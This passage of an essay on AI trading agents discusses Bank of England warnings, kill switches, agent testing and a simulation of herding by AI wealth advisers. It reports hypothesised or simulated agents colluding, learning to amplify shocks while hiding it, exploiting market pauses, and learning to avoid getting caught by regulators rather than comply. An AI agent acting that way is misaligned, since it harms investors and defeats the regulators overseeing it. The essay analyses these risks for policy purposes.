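Practitioners disagree about how quickly this will change. The traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in the job for a while. Mannix (2026), in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, reported the argument that agents can help human managers analyze investments, risks and portfolio choices on a scale that people can't manage alone. If so, prices should reflect more information. Nasdaq expected its learned waits to attract more investors to midpoint trading, which would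 add liquidity. Both benefits are plausible, but an agent that supplies liquidity on most days can still withdraw it when markets are stressed.

### Why trading records can't settle the cause

Kohli (2026) notes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that in 2024 the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, flagged herding and concentration as ways AI could threaten stability. Kohli also points out that data on AI agents' trades do not yet exist at scale. The field studies described earlier don't fill this gap, because Boehmer, Fong and Wu's study doesn't separate scripts from learners and Meng and Chen's portfolio data are only quarterly.

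Even if learned agents' trades were labelled, their effect on volatility would be hard to measure because the agents choose when to trade. Suppose that without them, a share's price would move 1% on a calm day and 3% on a rough one. Learned agents account for 20% of trading on calm days and 40% on rough days, when they have more to react to. Suppose too that they steady the price, with each 10 percentage points of their share of trading reducing the daily move by 0.1 percentage points. The price would then move 0.8% on the calm day and 2.6% on the rough one. A researcher comparing the two days would see volatility more than triple when the agents traded more, and could easily conclude that they caused the increase.

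Knowing which firm placed each order would help only a little in telling learned trading from scripted trading. Kirilenko and colleagues had every account's trades for the day of the Flash Crash and still had to infer what the fast traders' programs were doing. A firm can run scripts and learners through the same account, and it can retrain a learner overnight, so the account may behave differently the next day for no visible reason. Hall's remark about signals adds a further difficulty, because a program that looks scripted may carry out a strategy that a neural network found.

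An exchange could produce much better evidence. If Nasdaq had switched on its learned waits for a random half of its shares, comparing the two halves would have shown the waits' effect on spreads and volatility without a model of why investors trade. Schmitt's remedy for the forecaster, randomizing part of the trading, works for the same reason. A trading firm would find it harder to run this kind of experiment, since it would bear the cost and has no reason to publish the result.

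### The Bank of England's warnings

Without such evidence, the Bank of England has had to reason mostly from thought experiments and simulations. In the May 2024 speech, Hall imagined two agents, both deep neural networks, and emphasized that the risks came from possible future uses, not from anything visible in the market.

The first, "Val", estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. Hall expected Val to make prices more accurate and to beat human traders in calm years, which would draw more money into the strategy. As the strategy became crowded, traders would have to borrow more to keep up their returns. A shock unlike anything in the training data would then hit many indebted traders at once. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund run partly by Nobel laureates, which nearly collapsed in 1998.

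The second agent, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do next. Hall worried that it might find instability profitable and learn to amplify shocks, and that this behavior could stay hidden until a shock occurred.

Later experiments support the concern about Flo more than the one about Val. Dou's planning speculators learned to push a price away from its value because other traders would follow. The portfolio traders in Gufler and colleagues' market, which most resemble Val, made prices slightly calmer, although they couldn't borrow excessively and faced no shock from outside their training. Hall's evidence that Val would be brittle came from image recognition, where a change too small for people to notice made a network confidently label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. This shows that a network can be badly and confidently wrong, but it gives little indication of how often a small price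 change would flip a trading signal from buy to sell.

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets for the time being, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank would keep watching for herding and for new links between important markets, such as the British government bond market. This is consistent with the 2024 speech, which was about agents that firms might deploy later.

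The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter published in April 2026. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes the letter's plans, which included simulating herding that could worsen selloffs and working with foreign counterparts on how agents might affect trading. The Bank runs one joint project, Project Logos, with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The project puts AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers. This should give the Bank its own evidence, though a common weakness of such simulations is that someone has to invent the other traders.

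By June 2026 the tone had become more urgent. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Breeden warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). The worry was that agents would act alike, rather than irrationally, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. Breeden's most immediate concern, however, was the threat to cyber resilience rather than trading, according to Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks*.

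Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In 2024, Hall had already relied on Dou and colleagues' experiments, in which simulated agents colluded. The Bank's warnings partly rest on those experiments, so they should not count as independent confirmation of them.

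Two weeks later the Financial Policy Committee published its assessment that firms still made only limited use of autonomous agents in functions that matter to the whole system. It asked for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. On AI, the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) deals mostly with other risks, such as the complex and opaque financing of AI investment, swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings, and cyber and operational failures. It also mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control groups of interacting agents.

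The same summary describes herding that doesn't require AI. Hedge funds were using a lot of borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' government bonds, and their sales contributed to a rise in French yields, with little spillover to British bonds. AI agents would join a market where many traders already hold the same positions.

### Pauses and kill switches

A market-wide pause works even if nobody knows which programs are causing trouble. The five-second pause in E-mini trading probably helped in 2010, and it would have worked the same way if the sellers had been learned agents. However, the thresholds for pausing the whole market are high. US stock exchanges halt trading when the market falls by 7%, while the falls that AI agents caused in Kohli's simulation were mostly much smaller. Learned agents might also exploit the pauses. A script would sell just before a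 pause only if a programmer had thought of it, but an agent trained on data containing pauses might learn that doing so is profitable, and its selling would speed up the fall towards the threshold.

A kill switch stops particular agents instead. Hall proposed one for individual firms, as a backstop to automatic loss limits. The Bank has since considered broader switches that could halt trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In September 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch even before regulation is in place, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

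Whether a kill switch helps depends on what the agents are doing at the time. If they are selling into a falling market, stopping them removes that pressure. But suppose that learned market makers supply 60% of the waiting bids and that λ is $0.0001 per share. Switching them off leaves 40% of the depth, so each sale moves the price 2.5 times as far, and an order to sell 10,000 shares lowers the price by $2.50 instead of $1. A regulator would therefore need separate switches for agents that supply liquidity and agents that use it, though the same agent may do both within a minute. Switching off an agent also leaves its positions in place, and somebody still has to sell them.

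Speed is a further problem, because a person would have had only seconds to decide during the steepest part of the Flash Crash. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, Breeden said that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. A switch that must work in seconds has to be automatic, which makes it another scripted program. If many firms set their switches to trigger at similar losses, the switches will go off together.

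### Testing and accountability

Hall wanted firms to test agents in simulated markets that contain other learning agents, and to use adversaries that search for the conditions an agent handles worst. This seems right, because a test on historical data alone would not show how the agents affect prices and one another.

A firm can test its own agent only against guesses about everyone else's. If ten firms each choose between two versions of their agent every week, 1,024 different combinations could meet in the market, and a regulator that tested one combination would know little about the others. Tests also go out of date. Hall asked for continuous testing, partly because networks can forget earlier lessons as they learn new ones. Nasdaq compares each retrained model with the old one, but on fill rates and mark-outs, which are its own objectives. A firm that checks only whether profits have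 risen would deploy an agent that had learned to profit from instability.

Hall also suggested training agents to respect the regulators' rule book, much as one existing method has a language model judge its own answers against written principles. That might suit language models, but a Q-learning table can't process text, so its designers would have to turn each rule into a penalty in the reward. Some of the harmful behavior in the experiments also broke no obvious rule. For example, Dou and colleagues' speculators in the noisy market merely traded less than competitors would. Hall also saw a risk that an agent might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to comply.

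The safeguard with the firmest legal basis is the accountability of trading desk managers. Hall argued that a manager who deploys a complex model when a simpler one was available has chosen any difference in how the two behave and is responsible for it. The manager therefore cannot use the excuse that the model behaved differently from its explanation. This accountability gives firms a strong reason to be cautious, and Hall thought it was already doing so.

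Holding managers responsible has two limits. First, firms often buy AI from outside suppliers, which provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the Bank's survey considered most important, according to 凤凰网. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Second, herding can do damage even when every agent works as intended, as the Financial Policy Committee recognized. If fifty funds each sell 1% of their holdings because their risk limits require it, no manager has done anything wrong, and punishing all fifty would discourage sensible risk limits.

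### Would different models help?

If the danger is that agents act alike, an obvious remedy is to make sure firms use different models. Hall thought diversity could come from different data, settings or time horizons, but expected firms to converge on whatever worked best. Kohli's simulation of AI wealth advisers, published in October 2026, tests this remedy directly.

Each client in the simulation has an AI adviser built on a model from one of a few providers. The adviser checks the client's risk every day and sometimes revises its view of 20 large US shares. It revises more often after big market moves, when clients ask more questions. The advisers follow written rules and do not learn. About half sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve the client's holdings after a loss of 15%. Prices move with daily returns drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022, plus the effect of the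 advisers' trades. That effect grows with the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed, so selling four times as much moves the price twice as far.

Kohli measures the five-day fall that the advisers alone cause in the worst 1% of periods. This tail loss was 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The table shows how several changes affected the loss at the 5% share.

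| Change | What it acts on | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | Views | None measurable |
| Much more personal advice | Views | +6% |
| Large random noise in each adviser's views | Views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | Execution | −24% |
| A cap on the advisers' trading on heavy days | Execution | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | Risk rules | −52% |
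| The last three together | Execution and risk rules | −63% |

More diverse models didn't help because the advisers' views mostly move money from one share to another, leaving the total invested in shares about the same. The whole market falls when risk rules cause many clients to cut their shareholdings at the same time.

The square-root rule explains why some of the changes to views made things worse. Suppose two shares each have a daily volatility of 2%, and risk rules make advisers sell 10% of a day's volume in each. If no earlier orders are outstanding, both prices fall by about 0.63%. But if the advisers all like the first share and dislike the second, and have already bought 30% of a day's volume in the first and sold 30% in the second, the same selling lowers the first price by 0.20% and the second by 0.17%. The falls are smaller because each additional order moves the price less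 when there is already a large imbalance. The advisers' shared views therefore reduce the fall in the index, although they distort the price of each share.

Diversity among providers did reduce the damage from misleading news that reached only one of them. When Kohli fed five days of misleading bad news to a single provider's model, the index fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the advisers and by 0.19% if it served 10%. If the news reached every provider, the index fell by about 1.2% however many there were. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument that agents that follow the crowd when their own evidence is thin will herd even if they run on different models, so the remedy is to separate the environments in which they interact. It describes early experiments on whether AI agents herd as having mixed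 results.

The bad-news test also shows where Kohli's main result might fail. The result assumes that advisers normally have views about which shares to prefer, within a fixed overall allocation for each client. If real AI advisers often told their clients to sell all their shares, this advice would directly cause market-wide selling, and agreement between the models would matter more. The language models in Ouyang and Sui's markets expected price rises to continue, which suggests this could happen. Kohli also leaves out arbitrageurs, who might buy what the advisers sell or sell ahead of them.

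In the model, the combined changes to execution and risk rules cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, at no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash with the advisers managing 10% of the market, they deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the changes and 2.5 with them, though the second figure is very uncertain. In a replay of 2008, the market's lowest point was slightly higher with the advisers than without them, because they sold early and bought back before the end.

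The advisers barely changed ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A field study of average volatility could therefore miss their effect even if its data identified exactly which orders were theirs. Kohli proposes that advice platforms report only the total of their clients' trades, in a form that hides each client's data. A measure built from these totals, price volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses across simulated markets. The concentration of model providers, which regulators could measure much more easily, explained none of it.

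Giving clients different risk settings worked best here, but it may not be the most promising of these measures for learned agents. It is easy when a person writes the settings, but a learned agent arrives at its own selling point through training. Where selling before the others brings a better price, agents that start with different selling points could all learn to sell earlier. Limits on how much an agent may trade in a day don't have this problem, because they apply whatever the agent has learned. Nasdaq's agent has a limit of this kind, since it can't set a wait longer than 2.5 milliseconds however its weekly retraining turns out.
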